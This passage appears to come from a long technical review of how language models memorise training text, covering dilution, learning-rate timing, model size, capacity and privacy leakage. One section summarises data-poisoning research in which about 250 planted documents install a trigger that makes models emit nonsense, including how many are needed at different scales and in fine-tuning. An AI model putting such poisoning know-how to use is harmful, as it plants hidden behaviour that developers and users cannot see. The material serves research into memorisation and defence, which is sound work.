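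Bordt and colleagues also use the weight decay formula to estimate forgetting in models that are too expensive to retrain. According to the formula, the updates from the first 40 per cent of OLMo-7B's training run, and the first 10 per cent of Llama 3 405B's, have almost entirely decayed by the end of training. They treat these figures as a rough guide. Even after an update has decayed, the text that produced it may still have influenced later training.

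### Learning rate and spacing

A model has less time to forget copies of a text that appear late in training, but the learning rate is often low by then, so each update changes the weights less. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, OpenAI, October 2026) shows how much this can matter in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

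They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, to classify bank customers' questions. Some of the training examples also contained an invented customer name and a random four-digit code. After training, the researchers gave the model the example without the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by likelihood. With eight copies of each example, the median rank of the correct code, converted from their logarithmic scale, was roughly:

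| Position of the eight copies | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 780th | 23rd |
| Middle fifth | 23rd | 35th |
| Last fifth | 1st | 4,000th |

Later copies had a stronger effect when the learning rate was constant, but when it fell, copies in the last fifth of training had almost no effect, judged against the median rank of about 5,000 expected from a model that knew nothing about the codes. The comparison is clearest within each column, because Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the two training recipes for their performance on the task.

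Hubble's learning rate also fell, averaging about 15 per cent of its peak in the last quarter of training, but late copies still had the stronger effect. This may be partly because the rate never fell below a tenth of its peak. Advice about the order of training data may not carry over from one learning-rate schedule to another.

Spacing copies further apart in a run of fixed length does not have the same effect as dilution. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, on two copies of each secret. When the learning rate fell during training, the model memorised a secret better if the copies were 125 updates apart than if they were 16 apart, even when the second copy came at about the same point. With the wider gap, the first copy came earlier, when the learning rate was higher, which might explain the difference.

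In the 2025 experiments by Bordt and colleagues, questions whose copies were spread most evenly over training were memorised best, and better than questions whose copies tended to come late. This seems to conflict with Hubble, where texts were memorised better when their copies came in the last quarter of training than when they were evenly spread. But Bordt and colleagues scattered all their copies at random over the whole run, so the copies of a "late" question were only somewhat later than average, whereas the Hubble run put all the copies of every inserted text in the last quarter.

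### Longer training also makes a better model

Training on Hubble's longer corpus dilutes the inserted texts, but it also involves five times as many updates and a learning rate that falls more slowly, and it produces a more capable model. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25 per cent, the 8B model scored 28.0 per cent after 100 billion tokens and 53.9 per cent after 500 billion.

Measuring memorisation as the gain in likelihood over a standard model can make it look weaker than it is after a longer training run. A better model can already predict more of an ordinary passage, so memorising the passage raises its likelihood less. Suppose the standard model gives a passage a normalised log-likelihood of −2.6 after the shorter run and −2.4 after the longer one, while the perturbed models, trained with added copies of the passage, give it −2.0 after both. The gain from the copies has fallen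 from 0.6 to 0.4, although the passage is equally likely under both perturbed models.

Raw scores have the opposite problem, because a better model scores higher even on texts it has not memorised. An MMLU score of 60 per cent would suggest strong memorisation after the shorter run, but could be mostly general knowledge after the longer one. However, if both models saw the same number of copies and the longer-trained model has the lower raw score, its greater ability cannot explain the difference.

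*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) separates general ability from memorisation more clearly. The researchers trained small models on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, including zero. They then repeated the experiment with longer runs of up to 16 Chinchilla budgets, using new web text for the extra training.

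The longer runs lowered the loss on the test set for models trained on few or no copies of it, but raised the loss for models trained on many. More web text therefore made the models better at predicting mathematical solutions in general and worse at predicting the ones they had memorised. For models with 93 million parameters, longer training raised the loss once the training data included about one copy of the test set, which made up less than 0.1 per cent of the shortest corpus.

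Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate set of practice problems. This raised the loss on the test set for models that had trained on more than 10 copies of it. On new versions of the problems, which none of the models had trained on, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases. The models were getting better at this kind of mathematics while forgetting the particular solutions.

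General ability therefore cannot account for the effect of dilution. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the lower share and how much from the additional updates. Forgetting stalled when training repeated the same 100 million tokens, which suggests that updates without new text have much less effect, but that was a single experiment with a small model.

### Whether share alone decides

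Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorising a text depends on its frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Taken literally, this means that two texts with the same relative frequency should be memorised equally well, however long the training run.

Hubble comes close to directly testing whether a text's share of the training data alone determines how well it is memorised. A text with 16 copies in the 100-billion-token corpus has a similar share to one with 64 copies in the 500-billion-token corpus, where an equal share would take 80 copies. The spacing is also similar, with copies about 3,000 updates apart in the shorter corpus and 3,700 in the longer one. If only share mattered, the text with 64 copies should be memorised slightly less well, because its share is 20 per cent lower.

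Wei and colleagues compare the models at equal numbers of copies and do not report a test at equal share. Their published biography scores cannot show whether the models differ at equal share, because the available scores use different measures and are both at or near their maximum, which would hide any difference. The 8B model could supply almost every missing detail at 16 copies in the shorter corpus, and its loss separated biographies perfectly at 64 copies in the longer one.

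The timing runs rule out the literal version of the claim. The number of copies and their share of the training data were the same in every run, yet the final model had memorised the texts from the last quarter of training and not those from the first. At most, share could be decisive when copies are spread evenly over training.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested the claim another way in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, by lengthening the training run while keeping the share of biographies in the data fixed. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and reworded them from templates on each pass. When the biographies made up 20 per cent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the details after 32 billion tokens. It still recalled almost none after 512 billion tokens, when it had trained on each biography about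 3,000 times.

When the biographies made up more than 40 per cent of the data, the training needed to reach a given accuracy was roughly inversely proportional to their share, as it would be if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40 per cent, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell. At 25 per cent, it was more than 2.9 times what Gu and colleagues had predicted by fitting a power law to the higher shares.

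These results show that a low share can matter even when the number of exposures is very high, and that share alone is not enough to predict memorisation. At 20 per cent of the data, each of the 320,000 biographies accounted for about one token in 1.6 million. A 250-token passage with 256 copies has about the same share of Hubble's shorter corpus, and the Hubble models memorised such passages strongly. Gu and colleagues attribute the poor recall in their experiment to their model's limited capacity. The smallest Hubble model is about 17 times larger and had far fewer texts to memorise.

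Some results seem to conflict with a dilution effect. Wei and colleagues cite work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants texts in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted texts needed was nearly constant, however much other data the model was trained on.

The type of surrounding text matters as well as the amount. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed, so each extra copy of a secret replaced an ordinary example. In their experiment with screenshots, examples with secrets made up 46.08 per cent of the training data at 128 copies. Runs with more copies therefore had much less ordinary data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of repetition from that of the new mixture. Hubble largely avoids this problem because its insertions make up so little of either corpus.

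Other secrets in the data could change how well the model memorised a secret, even when that secret's number of copies stayed the same. In the bank experiment with a constant learning rate, codes with 4 copies had a median rank of about 970 when every code had 4 copies, but a median rank of 1 when the number of copies varied between codes. The two runs also differed in their total number of examples with codes.

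Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a text model, Qwen3-4B, on two groups of 64 codes, with eight copies of each code. They kept the first group in place and moved the second from just after it to just before it. The training examples were the same in both cases, but the model memorised 86 per cent of the codes in the first group better when the second group came before it.

Text that closely resembles an inserted text may therefore fail to dilute it, and could even help the model memorise it. In Hubble, the extra text in the longer corpus is ordinary web text, so the results apply most directly to dilution by unrelated text.

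## Model size, alone and together with dilution

A larger model memorises a text from fewer copies than a smaller model trained on the same data. Developers usually enlarge the model when they enlarge the training corpus, so size and dilution often increase together, with opposite effects on memorisation.

### The same copies in a larger model

Hubble's 1B and 8B perturbed models trained on the same 500 billion tokens, which contained the same inserted texts in the same numbers of copies. The table compares the loss-based membership inference scores that Wei and colleagues report for the two models, where 0.5 is chance:

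| Copies | Passages, 1B | Passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.0 | 0.748 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The passages come from unpopular Gutenberg books. The 8B model scored 0.73 on them at 16 copies, and the 1B model needed 64 copies to reach the same score. The model with about seven times as many parameters thus needed a quarter as many copies. The larger model's advantage was slightly smaller for biographies, where the 1B model at 64 copies did a little better than the 8B model at 16, and larger for MMLU questions, where the 1B model did much worse in the same comparison.

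These ratios are rough because the copy levels are a factor of four apart. The scores also vary by chance. The 8B standard model trained on none of these texts and still scored between 0.459 and 0.545 on the same groups, so the 1B model's 0.552 for passages at 16 copies is weak evidence that it had memorised them. At 256 copies the scores are too close to the maximum to compare.

Each score compares two groups of texts within one model, so the 8B model would not score higher just because it predicts ordinary text better than the 1B model does. Wei and colleagues also found stronger memorisation in the 8B model on their other tests. The fall in persona likelihood, however, was larger in the 1B models.

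Size may also affect which texts a model memorises. Wei and colleagues expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorise than those from obscure ones, because web text discusses popular books more. They saw no noticeable difference in the 1B models, but the 8B models gave slightly higher likelihoods to passages from popular books and reproduced slightly more of them.

The shape of the network matters less than its size. Wei and colleagues trained two more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, one with 8 layers and one with 32, and adjusted the layer width to keep the parameter count at about 1.2 billion. The 32-layer model memorised slightly more than the ordinary 16-layer model, and the 8-layer model memorised less. They did only one run at each depth. The 8B models have 36 layers, so a little of their advantage over the 1B models may come from depth.

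Bordt and colleagues found that size had a large effect in smaller models. They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on 7 billion tokens, and compared accuracy on inserted and held-back test questions, as in their dilution experiments. Inserting four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points at 124 million parameters, 11 at 350 million and 20 at 1.6 billion.

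When the corpus is fixed, a larger model gets less training data relative to its size. Seven billion tokens is almost three times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the 124-million-parameter model, but only about a fifth of that amount for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The comparison shows the effect of model size on fixed data, but developers rarely keep the data fixed when they build larger models.

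### Capacity and the competition for it

The simplest explanation is that a larger model can store more. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. By that estimate, the 1B Hubble model could store about 2.4 billion bits.

The inserted texts would take up little of this capacity. Most of the 79.9 million inserted tokens are repeats, and counting each text once leaves roughly 4 million. Even at 5 bits per token, memorising all of them would take about 20 million bits, or 1 per cent of the estimated capacity. The 1B model therefore had room for the 16-copy texts that it failed to memorise, but it was also using the same parameters to learn to predict 500 billion tokens of web text.

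Gu and colleagues studied this competition with their mixtures of invented biographies and web text. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, of which biographies made up between 10 and 40 per cent. For each mixture, models below a threshold size recalled almost none of the biographical details, but accuracy quickly rose past 60 per cent as size increased beyond the threshold. The threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the data.

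They found a similar threshold when they kept the model the same and changed the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing until biographies made up more than about 30 per cent of the data. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30 per cent of the data, but about 80 per cent of the details when they made up 40 per cent. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so they were not only a result of scoring by exact answers.

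The smallest of these models, with 70 million parameters, also had more than enough capacity for all the biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 140 million bits. If each of a person's five details had about a thousand equally likely values, a biography would contain about 50 bits, and all 320,000 biographies would contain 16 million.

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by treating a fully trained model as one that uses its limited capacity in whatever way lowers its average loss the most. An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a jump:

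1. Suppose that a detail about someone comes up once in every 100 million tokens. Storing one bit about it lowers the loss by one bit each time it comes up, which is an average of 10 billionths of a bit per token.
2. Suppose that a small model could instead use the same capacity to learn a little more about web text in general, and that this would lower its average loss by 40 billionths of a bit per token. Web text is the better use. It remains the better use however long training lasts, so the small model never learns the detail.
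3. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from learning one more. In a model three times as large, the gain might be 9.8 billionths. The detail is now worth slightly more than the next pattern, so this model stores it.

The figure of 9.8 comes from a power law, a relationship in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If the loss on web text is C + A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity and C, A and α are constants, then one more bit of capacity lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.283. Tripling the capacity therefore divides the gain by 3^1.283, or about 4.1. Setting the value of a stored detail equal to this gain gives the lowest frequency at which the detail is worth storing:

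threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The change was so sudden because the biographies in these experiments all occurred equally often, and so all became worth storing at about the same model size. In a corpus where texts occur at many different frequencies, they would become worth storing one after another as model size increased.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that occurred at different frequencies. The biographies made up 1 per cent of the training data. For models of several sizes, they found the frequency at which accuracy first dropped below 80 per cent. This threshold was inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.152, close to the predicted 1.283. With the measured exponent, doubling the model's size divides the threshold by about 2.2.

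The pattern was similar in finished models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, where larger models could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia topics than smaller ones could. The rate of improvement differed between families, and Gu and colleagues had to use page views as a stand-in for how often each fact occurred in training.

The theory also explains why one model learned more after part of its data was removed. The model, with 410 million parameters, recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies but kept biographies at the same proportion of the training data, accuracy rose to 37 per cent, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often. When they kept 62.5 per cent of the biographies, accuracy stayed near zero.

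For Hubble, this means that the 1B model could fail to memorise a text it had room to store, because the same parameters were better used for web text. But the theory describes a model at the end of ideal training and does not account for when the copies appear. The Hubble timing runs showed that this can determine whether the final model has memorised a text.

The thresholds will probably be less sharp for ordinary text, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, because some passages are much harder to learn than others. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, the proportion of book extracts that an ordinarily trained 3B model could reproduce grew with the number of copies without any sudden jump, and each further copy added less.

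### Interference from other training data

The capacity argument describes which texts are worth storing, but not how successive training updates lead a model to store them. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that larger models retain more of what they learn from rare examples because common examples interfere less with that learning.

They began with small networks that learned 32 numerical tasks at once, some of which came up far more often than others. The networks first learned whatever lowered the average loss most, which is the same rule that Gu and colleagues use. A narrow network never finished learning the common tasks, so those tasks kept producing large updates that overwrote what it had learned from the rare ones. In a wide network, the errors on the common tasks became small, and so did the updates from those tasks.

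Huang and colleagues then withheld a rare task for many updates, 1,280 in one case, and supplied all its missing examples in a single batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. The narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next one, while the wide networks kept enough to build on.

To see whether the same thing happens in language models, they trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They added examples of two artificial tasks that are unlikely to occur in ordinary text. One was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and the other was addition in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They used half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for training and kept the other half for testing.

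Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. They also did better on the test examples, so they had learned the rule behind the task as well as the examples themselves. When Huang and colleagues kept the number of comparison examples the same but supplied them in bunches up to 100 batches apart, the models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer.

They also measured interference more directly, in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. For each batch, they compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed these neurons with the direction that would improve the task. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the plus-or-minus figures are presumably standard deviations.

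An average above zero would, if anything, help the model learn the task. The harm seems to come from the large swings between batches, which Huang and colleagues attribute to chance collisions between ordinary text and the task. In the larger model, ordinary text barely disturbed these neurons.

If the same holds for memorised passages, larger models should forget them more slowly. Bordt and colleagues found this for test questions when they compared their OLMo-7B results with the same experiment on OLMo-1B. The larger model has 5.9 times as many parameters, and it took about 5.9 times as many tokens for its accuracy to fall as far as the smaller model's. The dilution needed before a model forgets a text therefore seems to grow roughly in proportion to the model's size.

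Interference is probably only part of why model size matters. Huang and colleagues say that their explanation of scaling is incomplete, and they did not test very long training runs. Their examples were only three tokens long, whereas a Hubble passage has about 250 tokens and follows no simple rule. The six Hubble timing runs all used 1B models, so they cannot show whether larger models retain passages for longer.

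### Growing the model and the data together

If larger models forget more slowly, a larger model might offset the dilution caused by a larger corpus. Bordt and colleagues tested this with four models that each trained for one Chinchilla budget, so that the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The gains in the table are the differences in accuracy between inserted and held-back questions, in percentage points:

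| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy on held-back questions | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies | Gain from 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

Each question's share of the training data fell by a factor of about 13 from the smallest model to the largest. Even so, the gain from four copies more than doubled between 124 and 774 million parameters, then stayed the same. Over this range, the increase in model size more than offset the dilution.

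The gain from 144 copies fell as the models grew because the larger models answered more of the held-back questions correctly, which left less room for a gain. All four models answered about 96 per cent of the questions copied 144 times correctly, so the fall does not show weaker memorisation. The other columns are affected in the same way, but less. One way to adjust is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible. On that measure, 12 copies produced 25 per cent of the possible gain in the smallest model, 46 per cent in the next, and 63 per cent in each of the two largest.

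The experiments on 7 billion tokens help separate the effect of model size from that of dilution. With four copies of each question, the gain was 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model on its full 32 billion tokens reduced its gain to 15.6. In this comparison, the extra parameters added about 15 points to the gain, and the extra data reduced it by between 4 and 5.

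It is hard to say what would happen in still larger models: the gains may have levelled off for good, or they may begin to fall. Bordt and colleagues saw no clear pattern across the four sizes.

The number of copies a model needs is the threshold frequency multiplied by the length of the corpus. In the power law measured by Gu and colleagues, the threshold frequency falls as the model's size to the power 1.152. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the number of copies therefore falls as the size to the power 0.152. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, would then need about 30 per cent fewer copies, a small change compared with the tenfold growth in data. This prediction is rough because it extends a result on 10,000 invented biographies well beyond the experiment.

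Hubble's passages suggest that a larger model doesn't quite make up for dilution. At a fixed corpus length, the 8B model needed about a quarter as many copies as the 1B model to memorise a passage. If the number of copies needed rose in proportion to corpus length, a model seven times as large, trained on a corpus seven times as long, would need about 1.7 times as many copies. But it isn't known whether the number does rise in proportion, and the same calculation for MMLU would be more favourable to the larger model.

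Two Hubble models, the 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens and the 8B model trained on 500 billion, come close to a direct test of size and dilution together. Both trained for three or four Chinchilla budgets. Wei and colleagues do not discuss this pair, because they base their conclusions on pairs that differ only in size or only in corpus length. The comparison would be worth making because it would cover passages and biographies as well as test questions.

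Dilution can still matter for large models, depending on how much faster the data grow than the model. Wei and colleagues list Llama 3.2 1B as having trained on about 9 trillion tokens, or more than 350 Chinchilla budgets, and Llama 3.1 8B on more than 15 trillion, or over 90 budgets. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, 15 budgets were enough to remove the effect of 12 copies on a small model's test score. A small model trained for a very long time should therefore memorise rare texts least. If a developer enlarges the model and the corpus at the same rate, however, the additional data may give little or no protection to a person whose chats appear a few times in the corpus.

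### Copies or share

The data-poisoning research that Wei and colleagues cite seems to contradict their conclusion about the share of training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens for its size. About 250 planted documents were enough to make every model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. These documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

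The attack failed with 100 documents. It therefore needed between 100 and 250 across the range of model sizes, even though the amount of other data grew more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether each group held model size constant. Hubble's test of dilution compares models of the same size, so nothing offsets the additional data. Souly and colleagues increased model size along with the data in their main experiment, as did Bordt and colleagues when training the four models whose gains rose and then levelled off. Souly and colleagues mention the same possible explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples.

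A better test of whether share matters is to change the amount of data without changing the model. Souly and colleagues did this by training their two smaller models (600 million and 2 billion parameters) on half and on double their Chinchilla budgets. The planted documents had a similar effect in each case, although their share of the data varied by a factor of four.

This is evidence against a simple rule based on share, but a fourfold range is narrow. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model's gain from 12 copies was no lower after two budgets than after one, and it disappeared only after much longer training. An experiment that stopped at two budgets would have found no effect of dilution on test questions either.

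The number of documents also makes an effect of dilution harder to see. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised the perplexity of the model's output (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the final increase was above 200 in every model. Hubble's results look similar at 256 copies, where even the 1B model trained on the longer corpus separated inserted passages from unseen ones almost perfectly. The effects of size and dilution in Hubble are clearest at 4, 16 and 64 copies.

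The stronger evidence for a fixed number comes from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on planted examples mixed with between 1,000 and 100,000 ordinary ones. Across this range, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Fine-tuning runs are short, though, so a model has little time to forget. At 32 examples per update, 100,000 examples take about 3,100 updates. If 250 planted examples were spread evenly over such a run, one would appear about every 12 updates. In Hubble's longer run, texts with 256 copies appeared about every 930 updates. A model may forget very little in 12 updates, and if so, adding more ordinary examples would hardly matter.

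When Souly and colleagues taught Pythia 6.9B a trigger and then trained the model on ordinary data alone for at least 1,700 more updates, the trigger gradually became less effective. This forgetting is the same process that seems to cause the effect of dilution, so with enough other data between the planted documents, their share of the training data would probably start to matter.

### Whether a trigger is like a passage

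Learning to respond to a trigger may still be easier than memorising a passage. The planted documents differ, but they all pair the same phrase with the same kind of output. To reproduce a 250-token passage, a model has to get every token right, and most of what it learns about one token doesn't help with the next. By the capacity argument, a trigger takes up little capacity and lowers the loss on many tokens, so it could be worth storing even if it appears less often in the training data than a passage would have to.

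Interference from other training text could widen the difference. A trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary text, so training on other documents does little to change what the model has learned about it. A book passage is made of common words, most of which are usually followed by different words elsewhere in the corpus. Training on ordinary text would then weaken the model's memory of the passage more than its response to the trigger.

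Rarity alone is not enough to explain this, because many private details are also rare. The random identification numbers in Hubble's biographies, for example, are as rare as a trigger, so ordinary text should seldom contradict them, but they are less simple because the model has to learn each character separately.

These explanations fit the results, but no experiment described here tests them. Hubble's training data contain repeated passages but no triggers, while the data Souly and colleagues used contain triggers but no repeated passages. A direct test would insert both into the same corpora, at the same numbers of copies, and lengthen the corpora while keeping the model's size fixed. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours would require more documents. Until someone runs the direct test, the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how many copies of a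 book passage or a chat a model needs to memorise it.

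## What memorising a text does for related facts that were never inserted

Memorising a text makes it more likely, but the effect on related statements is harder to predict. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, a model that has memorised a text describing a fact has also memorised the fact, though only in a low-level form. Later experiments show that the fact can be very hard to extract when the prompt differs from the memorised text.

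A test item can be related to an inserted text in several ways:

| Relation | Inserted text | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact, new prompt | A biography that includes a person's university | The university, after a prompt with only the person's name |
| Same fact, other wording | Many reworded versions of a biography | The original sentence about the university |
| Reversed fact | A sentence that leads from a name to an identification number | A sentence that leads from the number to the name |
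| Another item of the same kind | One person's biography | Another person's biography |
| Near-twin | A sentence with its gap filled in | A sentence with nearly the same words but a different answer |
| Implied fact | A person's chats | A list of that person's traits |

In the first three rows, the training data contain the fact, and only the prompt, wording or direction is new. In the other three, the fact is also new.

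### The same fact under a new prompt

Wei and colleagues tested the invented YAGO biographies in Hubble with four kinds of prompt:

- the whole biography except for one detail, including the text after the gap
- everything that comes before the detail
- the person's name and nationality
- the person's name alone

The model either chose the missing detail from 10 candidates (15 for email addresses) or wrote it itself. Prompts with text after the gap work only for choosing between candidates, because a model that writes from left to right can't use that later text when filling the gap.

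Accuracy was highest with the most context and fell considerably when the prompt contained only the name. It was also higher when the model chose the answer from a list than when it wrote the answer itself. With full context, the 8B model was almost always right after 16 copies, but this is weak evidence of what someone who knows only a name could extract.

The models were also generally worse at writing details that came later in the biography when the prompt was the name and nationality. The birthplace comes straight after the nationality in a biography, so a prompt for the birthplace matches the training text, but a prompt for the occupation leaves out four sentences that always came before the occupation in training.

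Three kinds of detail did not fit the general pattern:

- **Occupation.** With the name and nationality as the prompt, the models chose the right occupation less than half the time, even at high copy numbers, where they were nearly perfect on most other details. One possible reason is that the sentence about occupation begins with words such as "Dora is a", which could lead to almost anything.
- **Email address.** The models could recover addresses with every kind of prompt. The wrong candidates had many characters in common with the right one, but the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens still chose correctly for 86 per cent of biographies with many copies. In the sample biography, Dora Sloan's address is dora@gmail.com, so the name in the prompt may help the model write the address.
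- **Identification number.** The models could pick the right number from a list, but could not write it when the prompt contained only the name.

A few invented values show how the seemingly odd result for identification numbers could arise. Suppose a number is 20 tokens long. After the name alone, the model gives the correct first token a probability of only 0.001, because a general statement about the person is more likely to follow. Once the first token is in place, the model continues the memorised sequence and gives each later token a probability of 0.9. The log-likelihood of the whole number is then about −8.9, while a wrong number whose tokens each have a probability of 0.01 has a log-likelihood of about −92. The model would therefore pick the right number from the list, but would start writing it only about once in a thousand attempts.

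The standard models, which never trained on the biographies, are a necessary baseline because they could often guess a person's nationality from the name. The experimenters had chosen names to suit each person's nationality, so a model could guess correctly using general patterns it had learned from the web text.

### Verbatim memorisation and leakage through chat

Most people use language models by asking questions, so a good test of privacy is whether a question reveals a memorised detail. In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented biographies containing personal details, trained the models to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the details in several ways.

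Models that were better at memorising the biographies word for word did not necessarily reveal more through chat. Details were easier to extract from a model that was better at processing the information it had learned, even if it was smaller. Some details were also easier to extract than others, as in Hubble. These results suggest that ranking models by verbatim memorisation could give the wrong order of privacy risk.

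Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared the two kinds of prompt on the same secrets. They mixed 5,000 artificial medical records with 100 more, each ending in a made-up medication name, and included each of the 100 between 1 and 64 times. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B-Base and GPT-OSS-20B on this data with many methods, including some meant to reduce memorisation.

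For each method, they measured the likelihood the model assigned to the medication name after two kinds of prompt: the original record up to the name, and a question, such as which medication starting with "M" a particular patient had received. Across all the methods, the two measures had a correlation of 0.84 for Qwen and 0.85 for GPT-OSS, so methods that reduced one kind of leakage usually reduced the other.

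The agreement was much weaker where memorisation was strong. Among methods that left a typical token of the medication name with a probability above 1 per cent after the original record, the correlation was 0.39 for Qwen and 0.05 for GPT-OSS. Restricting the range tends to lower a correlation, so some of this drop is to be expected. But the methods with weaker memorisation also cover only part of the range, and their correlations were 0.98 and 0.68. Once a model has memorised a record well, further memorisation seems to be a poor guide to how it will answer questions about the patient.

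The question test doesn't measure only what the model has learned about a patient, because the question includes the medication's first letter. The model could do fairly well by recalling any of the made-up names that began with that letter, without linking the name to the right person.

Later training can also make memorised details easier to extract without teaching them again. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes experiments that further trained three models, with between 8 and 671 billion parameters, by rewarding correct answers to factual questions that involved no personal data. Afterwards, the models revealed more of the email addresses they had memorised from a collection of messages by Enron employees.

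The researchers also checked for decoy addresses that the models had never seen. The models produced none of these at any point, so they were not just guessing more often. The extra training had made stored addresses easier to retrieve. The experiments cover only one collection of emails and count only exact matches of addresses, so it is unclear whether other personal details behave the same way.

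### Facts learned from paraphrases

A model that sees the same wording every time can predict a detail from the exact words before it. If the wording varies, those words are a less reliable guide, and linking the detail to the person's name becomes more useful for prediction. To test whether this matters, Wei and colleagues trained two more perturbed models, with 1B and 8B parameters, on 100 billion tokens. They replaced the exact copies of each YAGO biography and MMLU question with paraphrases by GPT-4.1-mini. For example, a biography repeated word for word 64 times in the ordinary perturbed model's training data now appeared in 64 different versions. A program checked that every version of a biography still contained all the person's details.

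With the rest of the biography as context, the 8B model trained on exact copies chose the missing detail correctly 100 per cent of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases did so 89 per cent of the time. The loss is modest, given that the test used the original wording, which only the first model was trained on.

When the prompt contained only the name, the order reversed, and at high copy numbers the 8B model trained on paraphrases was more accurate than the one trained on exact copies. It had memorised the text less well but could use the facts more flexibly. This is bad for privacy, because someone trying to extract personal details is more likely to know a person's name than most of their biography.

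The benefit depended on model size and on the type of test. The 1B model trained on paraphrases did not produce the details when it had to generate them. A small model may store a link between a name and a detail less easily than it stores a fixed string, but two model sizes are too few to tell.

Varied wording does not always make a difference, either. Zhao and colleagues found similar leakage and general performance whether they fine-tuned for one pass on five different rewrites of each medical record or for five passes on a single rewrite. However, they rewrote every copy of a record separately, so a record with 64 copies already had 64 versions in the single-rewrite condition. This may be why the extra rewrites made little difference.

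After training on paraphrases of the MMLU questions, both models scored no better than chance on the originals, although the ordinary perturbed models had learned to answer exact copies. The biographies may have given a different result because every version of a biography contains the same name and details. An MMLU question ends with the letter of the correct option, and when the question is reworded, the model may have little left to connect with that letter. The models also had little skill to build on, since even the 8B standard model did only slightly better than chance on MMLU after 100 billion tokens.

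### Reversed facts

A model can learn that A is B and still fail to give A when asked about B, which researchers call the reversal curse. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The mayor of Elmford is Ruth Kane" many times. The training loss rewards the model for predicting "Ruth Kane" after "The mayor of Elmford is", but not for predicting "the mayor of Elmford" after "Ruth Kane is", because that sequence never occurs in the data.

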